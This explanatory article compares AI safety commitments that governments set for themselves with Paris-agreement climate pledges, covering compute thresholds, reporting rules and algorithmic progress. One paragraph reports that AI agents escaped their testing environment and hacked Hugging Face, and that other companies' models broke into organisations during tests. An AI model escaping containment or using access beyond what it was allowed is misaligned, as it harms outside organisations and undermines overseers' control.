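# Comparing AI Safety Commitments That Governments Choose for Themselves

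## What a nationally chosen AI safety commitment is, and why it is proposed

A nationally chosen AI safety commitment is a promise about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence that a government writes for itself instead of negotiating it with other governments. A government might promise to test the most capable AI systems built on its territory before companies release them, or to tell other states about serious accidents. Since 2025 a few writers have suggested that states make such commitments in parallel under common reporting rules, which would set what a commitment must state, when it is due and what a government must disclose about it. Their usual model is the Paris climate agreement of 2015, under which each country sets its own target for cutting emissions. No such scheme is in force for AI, and no government has yet made a commitment under one.

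### What a government can commit to

The commitments concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Private companies build most of these models, so a government's commitment is mostly about what it will require of the firms in its jurisdiction and how closely it will monitor them.

Any such promise must define which models it covers. Lawmakers have usually done this with a compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals since 2023, gives two reasons for this approach. More training computation has tended to produce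 more capable models, and officials can count chips and data centres. But the link between computation and capability is only an observed regularity. As algorithms improve, developers also need less computation for the same ability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models its drafters meant it to cover. The alternative is a capability threshold, which applies a rule to models above a set level of tested ability, for example in cyber attack.

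For models above the line, a government can promise testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The developer, a private auditor or an AI safety institute can run one. ("AI safety institute" here means a government body that tests advanced models, whatever its official name.) A promise to test is worth having, but testing cannot guarantee that a model is safe. The science is young, and Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can change the results considerably, that nobody can foresee every way a model might do harm, and that the British institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

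A government can also promise incident reporting, which requires companies to tell the authorities when a model has caused harm and may also require the authorities to tell other governments. It can promise security, especially for model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who steals them can remove the safety filters. Or it can promise to limit development, for instance by halting work on a model that does badly in its evaluations. Limiting development is probably the greatest sacrifice, since a firm that stops may fall behind a foreign competitor that continues.

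Other states have a stake because an AI model can cause harm outside the country that built it. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their models had also broken into other organisations during tests, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he wanted international safeguards because the risks cross borders.

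States also affect one another through competition. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, most are wary of regulating AI too aggressively because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. A lenient state therefore exposes other states to its companies' accidents and increases their risk of losing innovation if they regulate more strictly.

### One negotiated rule, or a commitment from each state

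Governments could respond by agreeing on a single rule. Scholefield and colleagues propose one in what they call a conditional AI safety treaty. All parties would accept the same compute threshold, which the AI safety institutes would set and revise. Above the threshold, a developer would have to let an institute or another public body examine the model, including its inner workings, during development. Accredited private auditors could check the firm's security and risk management. If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. "Conditional" therefore seems to refer to the developer's work, which may continue only while the institutes are satisfied.

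To catch cheating, the parties would trace chips through customs and financial records, search for data centres by remote sensing and admit inspectors. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally like the treaty to cover military models too, and think it can be effective only if the United States and China join.

Even people who want a common threshold would have trouble agreeing on the number. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collected would start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory could build models, and a third, above which nobody could. Other campaigners leave computation aside and, in an open letter whose signatories include the physics Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, ask governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines". *World leaders demand consensus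 on AI safety in open letter*, Semafor's report on the letter, calls it unlikely that the United States or China would slow down to enact them.

Under the other design, called pledge and review, governments negotiate only the form of the commitments, and each state writes its own. They might agree that every commitment must name the models it covers, the action the state will take, the date and the evidence the state will publish. One state might then commit to having its AI safety institute test every model above 10²⁶ FLOP before release, while another might commit to licensing the data centres where companies train such models. Neither would have to persuade the other to accept its choice. The states then submit to a shared review of what they announced and what they did. After some years, each makes a new commitment, which its partners hope will be stronger.

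Scholefield and colleagues describe several designs between these two options. A framework convention begins with broad duties and leaves the specific ones to later protocols. Robert Trager and others have proposed an international organisation that would certify whole states against common standards, with certified states restricting trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Both designs still require someone to settle the content of the protocols or standards, a step that self-chosen commitments are supposed to avoid.

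### What states would gain and lose by choosing for themselves

The main argument for self-chosen commitments, drawn from climate diplomacy, is that more states will make them. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, countries negotiated binding emissions targets collectively. The strictness of those targets probably kept some large polluters out, including the United States, according to the Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* (2025). *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) adds that the protocol exempted China as a developing country. This mattered to American politicians, who saw that they would be capping their own economy while a competitor burned coal without limits. The Paris climate agreement let each country choose its own target, and it has more than 190 parties.

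Much of this may not carry over to AI. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so every additional party brings some emissions under the agreement, but frontier models come from very few countries. Perlo thinks India, Russia and Brazil are unlikely ever to matter as much in AI as they do in emissions. A scheme with 190 members would leave out most frontier development if the United States and China did not join. The other members could still contribute, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global and they decide which products to admit to their markets. For AI, though, the argument that self-chosen commitments increase participation depends largely on whether the United States and China would be more willing to sign something they had written themselves.

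Differences between legal systems are a stronger reason for the design. Scholars quoted in the Harvard International Review describe American regulation of AI as market-driven, European regulation as rights-driven and Chinese regulation as state-driven. A single rule has to fit all three, while a self-chosen commitment can use whatever instruments a state already has. There is also a political reason. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that the United States would not join a Chinese proposal, and that other countries would hesitate to follow one for fear of losing access to American chips and models. If so, a scheme in which no country has to give way to a rival on the content of the rules looks more promising. It would still face the other obstacle Leicht identifies, which is that making rules verifiable currently requires more of both powers than their domestic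 politics will allow.

Self-chosen commitments might also be quicker to start, since governments have less to settle when they do not bargain over content, and easier to revise, since no treaty has to be reopened. The record on speed is less encouraging. Perlo counts 21 years of climate conferences before governments signed the Paris climate agreement, whose core emissions cuts are not binding. Governments spent part of that time trying and failing to negotiate targets, so the delay is only partly evidence against self-chosen ones. But negotiated rules can also come quickly. Josephine Schwab, who works on climate and international governance, points out in *Governing the Unprecedented* that governments agreed within two years on the Montréal Protocol of 1987, a common rule on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

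The case against self-chosen commitments is that states will choose weak ones. A state bears the whole burden of its own restraint but shares the benefit with everyone, so it is tempted to promise little and benefit from other states' caution, which economists call free-riding. The Harvard International Review essay lists the ways this has happened under the Paris climate agreement. The agreement legally obliges states to submit targets, but not to meet them. Some governments set targets they cannot reach, and others aim low because they expect no consequences. Governments may also hesitate to punish a neighbour's failure for fear of drawing attention to their own.

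It is hard to say whether the temptation to free-ride would be greater in AI than in climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions gets only a small share of the benefit, whereas a country that stops a dangerous model protects its own citizens among the first, so some restraint might be in its own interest. But governments may fear that AI will help a rival win a war, and they have no such fear about a rival's coal plants.

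### Who proposes a climate-style agreement for AI

Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, makes the more ambitious proposal in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, an essay that Pearls and Irritations ran in August 2026. She takes voluntary commitments, regular updates, mutual pressure and broad participation from the Paris climate agreement. From nuclear non-proliferation, she takes the lesson that testing, limits and verification have to make up for a lack of trust between states. Verification here means establishing whether a state's claim is true, using evidence that the state does not fully control.

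Palacio wants common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reporting, shared evaluation standards, protection of model weights and rules for using AI in sensitive sectors. Systems that pose risks to cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decisions would undergo independent testing. Technical bodies would help review and tighten these measures over time, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

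That list leaves states less to choose than the comparison with climate suggests. If the definitions, thresholds and evaluation standards are common and incident reporting is mandatory, governments will already have negotiated much of the content, and each would mainly choose how much further to go. Palacio also leaves open the hardest questions, which are who would test a model that its home state treats as a military secret and what the consequences would be.

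The proposal in the Harvard International Review is much more modest and more ambivalent. According to the essay, most experts who compare AI with climate change would prefer a monitoring body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments, to a treaty. The essay nevertheless concludes in favour of a wide multilateral agreement, chiefly because it could symbolise that diplomacy is still possible. It lists no duties for states and warns that China and the United States may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than they were on climate.

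Schwab thinks that people in AI safety should study climate governance, but largely for its failures. One of her objections, made in reply to a reader of her Effective Altruism Forum post *What AI governance can learn from climate*, is that countries could leave the Paris climate agreement without penalty, which she regards as part of the reason it failed. Donald Trump has withdrawn the United States from it twice. The Montréal Protocol included trade measures against countries that stayed out, and Schwab suggests that conditions on market access, or links to legal liability, could similarly penalize opting out of an AI agreement.

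Some evidence supports her. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain means of enforcement. But a government that expects penalties for leaving has a reason not to join, and ease of joining was the main attraction of self-chosen commitments. Penalties on states that never join, as well as on those that leave, would ease that problem, but only if the states imposing them controlled markets that the outsiders needed.

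Schwab's other advice would also give governments less freedom to choose their own commitments. She argues that the Montréal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators. She would make particular capability benchmarks legally binding, so that a model must pass them before deployment, though she concedes that the pace of development has made such benchmarks hard to set. She would also have campaigners work through existing political channels, where climate groups have spent decades building trust.

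### Where governments stand

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal to companies and governments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed 22 supporters that day from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the count as 21 countries and the Commission. The Finnish list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and remains open to other leaders. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

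The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). These proposals are closer to the negotiated design than to pledge and review. However, the Call is not binding, and it contains no thresholds and no national commitment that anyone could later check.

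Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years, during which companies would carry on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said the European Union and the American government could act now by enforcing the laws they already have. His objection also applies to a climate-style scheme, but less strongly, because a state could commit to enforcing an existing law.

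China has preferred to make its own proposals, including a Global AI Governance Initiative. It has not signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty open to countries outside Europe. Some scholars quoted in the Harvard International Review take this as a sign that Beijing wants to write international rules, not just receive them from the West. Drafting its own commitment would partly satisfy that wish, though someone would still have to write the common reporting rules.

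Trump was blunter at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, where he told other governments that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as the Global Times reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His government is still willing to hold some talks, since his officials had met Chinese leaders two days earlier and pledged further discussions on AI safety. His statement could be read as leaving room for a scheme in which the United States alone decides what it promises, though he left the Paris climate agreement even though it let the country set its own target.

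## How the Paris climate agreement makes self-chosen pledges comparable

Under the Kyoto Protocol, negotiators made the targets comparable by writing them all in the same form. Each industrialised country accepted a limit stated as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The limits covered the same gases and the same five years, 2008 to 2012, so anyone could compare the European Union's 8 percent cut with Japan's 6 percent cut. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 percent of the excess. Canada, which was heading for a large excess, withdrew before the penalty could apply.

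The Paris climate agreement has neither the common form nor the penalty. Governments choose even the kind of target they set, so any comparability has to come from rules about what they disclose.

### What the treaty obliges states to do

Most of those rules start from Article 4 of the *Paris Agreement*, published by the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Under that article, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive pledges, called nationally determined contributions, and shall pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" them. In treaty language, "shall" marks a legal duty. The drafters applied it to having a pledge and trying to meet it, but described the pledge itself only as something the state "intends to achieve". A government that submits a target, takes real measures and still misses the target by half has probably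 broken no rule.

Other verbs in the article are weaker. Each new pledge "will" go beyond the previous one and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", which the state judges for itself. Lawyers generally read "will" as a strong expectation, not a duty. Some of the weakest wording covers absolute targets for the whole economy, which would have done most to put all pledges in the same form. Developed countries "should" set such targets, and the treaty only encourages developing countries to move towards them over time.

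The agreement sets firmer rules for when pledges are due. Each party must communicate one every five years, and the secretariat records it in a public registry. But the treaty did not fix the period that a pledge has to cover, and only required governments to consider common time frames later. In 2021 they agreed to encourage pledges made in 2025 to run to 2035, those made in 2030 to run to 2040, and so on. Encouragement seems to have been enough to align most new pledges. By March 2026 the vast majority of states with new pledges had set targets for 2035, according to *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026), an analysis by the International Energy Agency.

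A state may also revise its pledge between deadlines "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". The clause does not mention weaker pledges, and lawyers have disagreed about whether it rules them out.

### What each pledge must disclose

When governments adopted the treaty in 2015, they invited states to make their first pledges clear and understandable, and listed information, such as a base year, that a pledge "may include, as appropriate" (UNFCCC 2015). Three years later, they made such information mandatory for second and later pledges. Decision 4/CMA.1, in UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018), lists what states shall provide. Decisions of this kind do not normally bind states as a treaty does, but this list has legal force because Article 4 of the treaty says that parties shall supply the information in accordance with such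 decisions. In *Technical Details*, the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, describes the 2018 list as much more detailed than the 2015 one.

The list has seven headings. Under the first, a state must name its base year or other starting point and give the value of its indicator, such as total emissions, at that point. It must also express the target as a number relative to that value, name its data sources and say when it might revise the starting figure. The second and third headings cover the pledge's start and end dates and the sectors and gases it includes. The fourth covers planning, including public participation and how the state took account of the latest collective assessment of progress. Under the fifth, the state sets out its assumptions and methods, including how it constructed any projected baseline.

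Under the last two headings, a state must explain why it considers its pledge fair and ambitious in its circumstances, and how the pledge contributes to the treaty's goals. Since the decision prescribes no measure of fairness, one government can point to its low emissions per person, another to its small share of the world total, and a third to how steeply its emissions will have to fall. Readers can therefore see how each state justifies its pledge but cannot rank the justifications.

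All of this applies only "as applicable". A state whose pledge consists of policies, without a numerical indicator, gives "other relevant information" instead.

A second annex governs how states later account for their pledges. They must use methods and metrics assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), so that all states convert methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent in the same way. They must keep the same definitions, data sources and methods from when they announce a pledge to the final accounting, and disclose any changes. They should try to cover every category of emissions, keep counting any category they have included, and explain what they leave out. States whose pledges do not fit the IPCC's methods describe the methods they use instead.

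Governments have never agreed on which kinds of target are acceptable. In 2018 they postponed until 2024 further guidance on the "features" of pledges, a term that could cover whether a target must be a number or apply to the whole economy. C2ES (2024), a paper by an American climate think tank, listed changes since 2018, including the new information rules and the first collective assessment. The talks still produced no guidance. Governments failed again at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, and the item passed automatically to the next session's agenda (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Third World Network). Governments are also due to begin reviewing the information list in 2027 and to make a decision in 2028.

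### Three pledges converted into tonnes

An example with invented numbers shows why these details matter. Suppose three countries have economies of the same size and each emitted 100 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025. Each makes a pledge for 2035. Country A promises to emit 20 percent less than in 2025. Country B promises to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 40 percent. Country C promises to emit 30 percent less than its officials project it would emit without new policies.

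Country A's pledge converts directly into 80 million tonnes. B's limit depends on how much its economy grows. If GDP rises by 20 percent over the decade, B may emit 100 × 1.2 × 0.6 = 72 million tonnes, and if GDP rises by 60 percent, 100 × 1.6 × 0.6 = 96 million. C's limit is 70 percent of its projected emissions without new policies. If those would reach 110 million tonnes with slow growth and 150 million with fast growth, C may emit 77 million or 105 million tonnes, depending on which projection is used.

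| Emissions in 2035, million tonnes | GDP grows by 20% | GDP grows by 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Country A: 20% below 2025 | 80 | 80 |
| Country B: 40% less per unit of GDP | 72 | 96 |
| Country C: 30% below projected baseline | 77 | 105 |
| Any of the three without new policies | 110 | 150 |

With slow growth, B's pledge is the strictest and A's is the most lenient. With fast growth, A's pledge becomes the strictest, while C's pledge allows it to emit more than it does today. The ranking changes even though no government has changed its pledge.

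C's pledge also depends on whether its officials update the baseline. If they fix it at 150 million tonnes and growth is slow, C may emit 105 million tonnes in a decade's time instead of the 110 million it would have emitted without the pledge. Its "30 percent" cut would then be less than 5 percent. An optimistic or dishonest growth forecast would be enough to produce this result. The We Mean Business Coalition, which campaigns for climate policy on behalf of companies, likewise argued that the method used to project a baseline could materially affect the ambition of a pledge.

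Real pledges have the same problem. In September 2025 China promised to cut its net emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035, while the European Union proposed a cut of 66.25 to 72.5 percent from 1990 levels by the same year, according to Hindustan Times' *UN assessment finds nations delaying crucial climate action* (2025). Converting the Chinese figure into tonnes requires knowing or assuming the level of the peak. The European target is also imprecise, since emissions at the weaker end of its range would be more than a fifth higher than at the stronger end.

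Even a perfect conversion into tonnes would not show which government was making the greater effort. In *Comparing Emissions Mitigation Efforts Across Countries* (2017), the economists Joseph Aldy and William Pizer, writing with Keigo Akimoto, wanted a measure of effort that would capture everything a state does, that outsiders could reproduce, and that would work for as many countries as possible. They compared the pledges of China, the European Union, Russia and the United States on emissions, prices and costs.

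Each kind of measure has a weakness. Emissions are relatively easy to observe, whether one counts the change from a base year, the amount per unit of GDP or the distance from a projected baseline. But they also fall in a recession, without any effort from the government. A carbon price shows how strongly a state discourages the next tonne of emissions, but it doesn't reflect regulations that work without a price. Cost as a share of national income comes closest to what most people mean by effort, but nobody can observe it directly, so economists must estimate it with models that disagree. Aldy and Pizer therefore favoured using several measures together.

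A related paper by Aldy, Pizer, Massimo Tavoni and colleagues, *Economic Tools to Promote Transparency and Comparability in the Paris Agreement* (2016), shows how much the choice of measure matters. They ran the first pledges through four economic models and found that richer countries had generally promised larger cuts at higher cost. The cost of cutting the last tonne differed about a hundredfold between countries and rose almost in step with national income. Total cost tracked income less closely, partly because climate policy changes the prices at which countries trade.

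The official process includes no such ranking, but outsiders produce rankings using what governments disclose under the information rules. For example, *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), a brief from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, evaluates the ambition of the G20 economies' pledges. The rules don't specify how to measure effort, so analysts still argue over which measure to use.

### Reports, reviewers and the collective assessment

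Article 13 of the treaty requires each party to publish an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress on its pledge. Under the rules adopted in 2018, most states must do so every two years in a biennial transparency report. A briefing note, UNFCCC (2021), lists the standard forms that officials were to develop: tables for emissions, progress on pledges and financial support, an outline for the report, and an outline for the experts who review it. The note also provides for training those experts.

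All parties use the same reporting forms, but their duty to complete them varies. One table lists each national policy with an estimate of the emissions it has cut or is expected to cut. According to notes reproduced by PATPA, a partnership that helps officials apply the rules, each state must give these estimates "to the extent possible". Developing countries that lack the capacity are only encouraged to provide them. The least developed countries and small island states may decide whether to submit a report at all.

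International experts then check each report against the reporting rules, consider the state's progress towards its own target and suggest improvements. The 2018 rules forbid them to make political judgements or to assess whether a pledge or a domestic policy is adequate. An expert can therefore tell a government that it has not explained its baseline, but not that its target is too low. Afterwards, other governments can ask the reporting state questions in a step called facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress.

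Governments assess whether pledges are adequate only for all countries together, in the global stocktake. Every five years they review their collective progress towards the treaty's goals, and each state must take the outcome into account in its next pledge. The first stocktake ended in 2023. The second is due in 2028, though National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* notes that the IPCC's next report may not be ready in time. The stocktake can establish that the pledges add up to too little without anyone having to say whose pledge is to blame.

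A committee oversees compliance in a way that Article 15 calls "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can take up a case on its own initiative when a state has not submitted a pledge or a mandatory report, but it may not consider the content of the pledge. It can talk to the government, help it find assistance, recommend an action plan or publish a finding that the state missed its deadline. It has no power over a state that submits its pledge and reports on time but misses its target, whereas the Kyoto Protocol's committee could take away part of a country's future emissions allowance.

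A state can also leave the agreement on a year's notice. The United States began to withdraw in January 2025 and left in January 2026, which, as the IEA notes, meant abandoning its 2021 and 2024 pledges.

### How well the reporting rules have worked

The deadline for the latest pledges was in February 2025, nine months before that year's conference, and only about a dozen states met it. By 30 September, the cut-off for the UN's annual synthesis, 64 of the 195 parties had submitted pledges, according to the Hindustan Times. Another 53 followed in November alone, as the conference approached. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) counted 128 by the end of the year, while more than 50 governments had postponed their pledges to 2026 for political and operational reasons.

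By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges, according to a draft of the conference's main decision, UNFCCC's *DRAFT TEXT* (2026). This would leave 27 of the 194 remaining parties without one, 21 months after the deadline. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments rejected the later "Antalya pact" that grew out of these talks, with the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries objecting. The dispute was over fossil fuels and finance, so it does not affect the count.

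The first transparency reports under the Paris agreement were due at the end of 2024. In November 2026 the UNFCCC counted 140 reports and 112 completed expert reviews, and 80 parties had reached the stage where other governments question them. Some of the states that had not reported were not required to. The reports cover around 85 percent of global emissions, according to *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), a dispatch from the Emirati news agency WAM. However, they arrive late. The first round covers 2020 to 2022, and some states will not have filed their first report when the second is due on 31 December 2026.

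The pledges have also become easier to compare. Of the 64 parties in the 2025 synthesis, 89 percent had economy-wide targets, up from 81 percent in their previous pledges. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) cautions against drawing global conclusions from so few parties, and the governments that submitted early may well have been more diligent than the rest. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the 2018 list and how much from a decade of practice. Still, the rules appear to have achieved a fair part of what their drafters wanted. A large majority of states now describe their targets in a common format, and most have opened their figures to experts whom other governments helped to choose.

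### How much the pledges have achieved

The results for emissions are much worse. If every state carried out its latest pledge, global emissions in 2035 would be 6 percent below their 2019 level, according to the UN synthesis of October 2026 as summarised in The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026). The cut would be 9 percent if countries also met the targets they have made conditional on, for example, outside support. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60 percent, and limiting it to 2°C about 37 percent. The synthesis covers 127 pledges from 154 parties, because European Union members submit a joint pledge. It concludes that collective progress in lowering projected emissions remains "substantially off track", according to the secretariat's summary in UNFCCC's *Insights from the latest UNEP Emissions Gap Report*.

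A year earlier, the UN had estimated 10 percent, then about 12 percent in an update that Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, sent to governments. The fall to 6 percent does not mean that states weakened their promises by half, because analysts in 2025 had to model the many pledges that had not yet arrived and still counted the United States, according to the Straits Times article.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses a different base year from the secretariat. It expects emissions to fall by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035 if the pledges are fully implemented, but a cut of 45 percent would be needed to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as still possible, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). UNEP's range cannot be compared with the secretariat's 6 percent until both are converted to the same base year, and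 the pledges themselves need similar conversion.

Defenders of the treaty prefer to compare current pledges with earlier projections. Before 2015 some projections showed the world warming by more than 4°C, while full implementation of current pledges would now mean about 2.6°C. Stiell contrasted his figure of a 12 percent cut with the rise of 20 to 48 percent by 2035 in earlier scenarios. The treaty explains only part of these large differences. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become far cheaper, and governments would have built many of them without any pledge. The high scenarios also assumed little or no climate policy, which makes the improvement look bigger. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so its share of the credit is a matter of judgement.

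There is little evidence so far that each round of pledges pushes states to do more, which would be a better argument for the design. The IEA found that the new pledges imply no larger yearly reductions than the previous ones, which ran to 2030. PBL projects a widening gap between emissions and a path consistent with the treaty's goal. A state can meet the expectation that each pledge go further than the last just by continuing the same slow decline for five more years, because its 2035 target will then be lower in tonnes than its 2030 target.

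In 2025, 88 percent of the parties with new pledges reported that they had taken the stocktake's results into account, according to *World enters ‘new era’ of climate action* (Lennon, 2025), an article for the UN's news service. The WAM dispatch gives 90 percent for 2026. But the information rules require a statement on this point, so the figures may reflect little more than states completing the form.

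Anne Olhoff, a co-author of UNEP's report, attributed the rise in projected warming since 2025 to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of historical emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). American emissions grew by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than those of any other country.

Yet the American withdrawal improved one of the treaty's indicators. UNEP measures the gap between the cuts that states have promised and the cuts their current policies would deliver, and in 2026 this gap appeared to have narrowed. According to the Mail & Guardian article, this was mainly because UNEP had replaced the abandoned American pledge with a projection of American policies. Without that change, states had made little overall progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges.

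## What it means for two AI safety commitments to be comparable

AI safety commitments are harder to compare than climate pledges because they have no common unit. Economists can convert most climate pledges into tonnes of emissions, and they still disagree about which government is trying harder. People also mean different things by "comparable", so common reporting rules could make commitments comparable in one sense but not in another.

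### Description, effort and result

Two commitments are comparable in description if they use the same terms and fields, so that a reader can set them side by side. They are comparable in effort if the reader can tell which requires more of the state that made it, and comparable in result if the reader can tell which reduces risk more.

Comparability of description is the least demanding kind. Governments only have to answer the same questions in the same vocabulary. They don't have to adopt similar rules, which would be what Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call regulatory interoperability, meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between countries' rules, partly to make trade easier. Even a shared vocabulary takes some work. By January 2025 about 13 American states had issued executive orders on AI, and Faveri and colleagues cite a finding that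 the orders did not define AI consistently.

Describing two commitments in the same terms does not show which is more demanding. Suppose one government promises to license every data centre that could train a frontier model, and another promises to test every frontier model before release. Both governments state what their commitment covers, who is responsible, when the duty starts and what evidence they will publish. Licensing takes inspectors and may slow construction, while testing takes specialists and may delay products. A reader could compare the stated details in a table but would still have no common measure for weighing these burdens.

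Two commitments can also be comparable in effort but not in results. Suppose two governments promise to test the same models by the same methods, but only one repeats the tests after every update. That government has promised more, but it reduces risk more only if the repeated tests find dangers that the earlier ones missed and somebody acts on the findings. Repeating the tests won't help if the method cannot detect those dangers. The results also depend on where a commitment applies, since a light duty on a leading developer may reduce risk more than a heavy duty in a country with no frontier developers.

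### Why AI safety has no equivalent of the tonne

AI safety measures do not add up the way emissions cuts do. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, so a country that halves its emissions has done half of what it would do by eliminating them. But if a country has ten frontier models and one is dangerous, testing only the other nine achieves almost nothing, and nobody knows beforehand which one is dangerous.

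Measuring harm directly does not work well either. Nobody can count the disasters a rule prevented, and the worst ones people worry about have never happened, so there is no past rate to compare with. Governments could count reported incidents, but a government that requires companies to report them will record more than one that never asks.

Governments' AI safety commitments are hard to compare partly because it is hard to show that even a single system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aircraft engineers can write one because they specify the system in advance and can list most of the ways it might fail. AI developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and its behaviour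 changes with the wording of a prompt, further training and the tools around it. Often there is no agreed correct answer to test against, so developers argue that a new system is no worse than an existing one, which may never have been certified itself.

Organisations also lack a common vocabulary for their claims. Two teams may mean quite different things by a "robustness claim", which, according to Lee and colleagues, makes safety claims "incomparable" between organisations. A government's commitment covers several companies, which multiplies the problem.

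Any comparison of effort or result therefore has to rely on a proxy, and the obvious proxies fail in different ways.

### Training compute

Training compute is the closest thing to a physical unit for comparing AI safety commitments. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that officials can measure compute and deny people access to it, and that few companies make the necessary chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that compute allows early intervention. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), regulators have mostly used compute thresholds, while the leading developers have tied their own safety frameworks to capability.

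A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. A rule fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would cover today's model but not an equally capable one trained two years later with a ninth of the compute.

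Threefold is a fairly conventional figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 2.83 times a year, which means that the compute required halves every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two others, of about three and about four times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, also from a 2024 study. Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, gives an estimate of about 60 times a year. This estimate concerns how quickly other developers can match an existing capability with less compute, which is also what matters for a threshold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research group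 that tracks AI development, gives a best guess of about ten times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 3 times (close to the 2024 estimate) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
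| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

The published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, according to the same Epoch AI article, and all rest on little data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy too soon to measure a long trend. One method fits a line through the few models that reached a chosen level of capability with successively less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of this method could produce an "improvement" of 5¹² (about 240 million) times a year.

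The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: a new model architecture and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, developers working far below a threshold gain less from new methods than the headline figures suggest, and a fixed threshold would lose effectiveness more slowly. But the experiments behind the claim used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates their results by five orders of magnitude.

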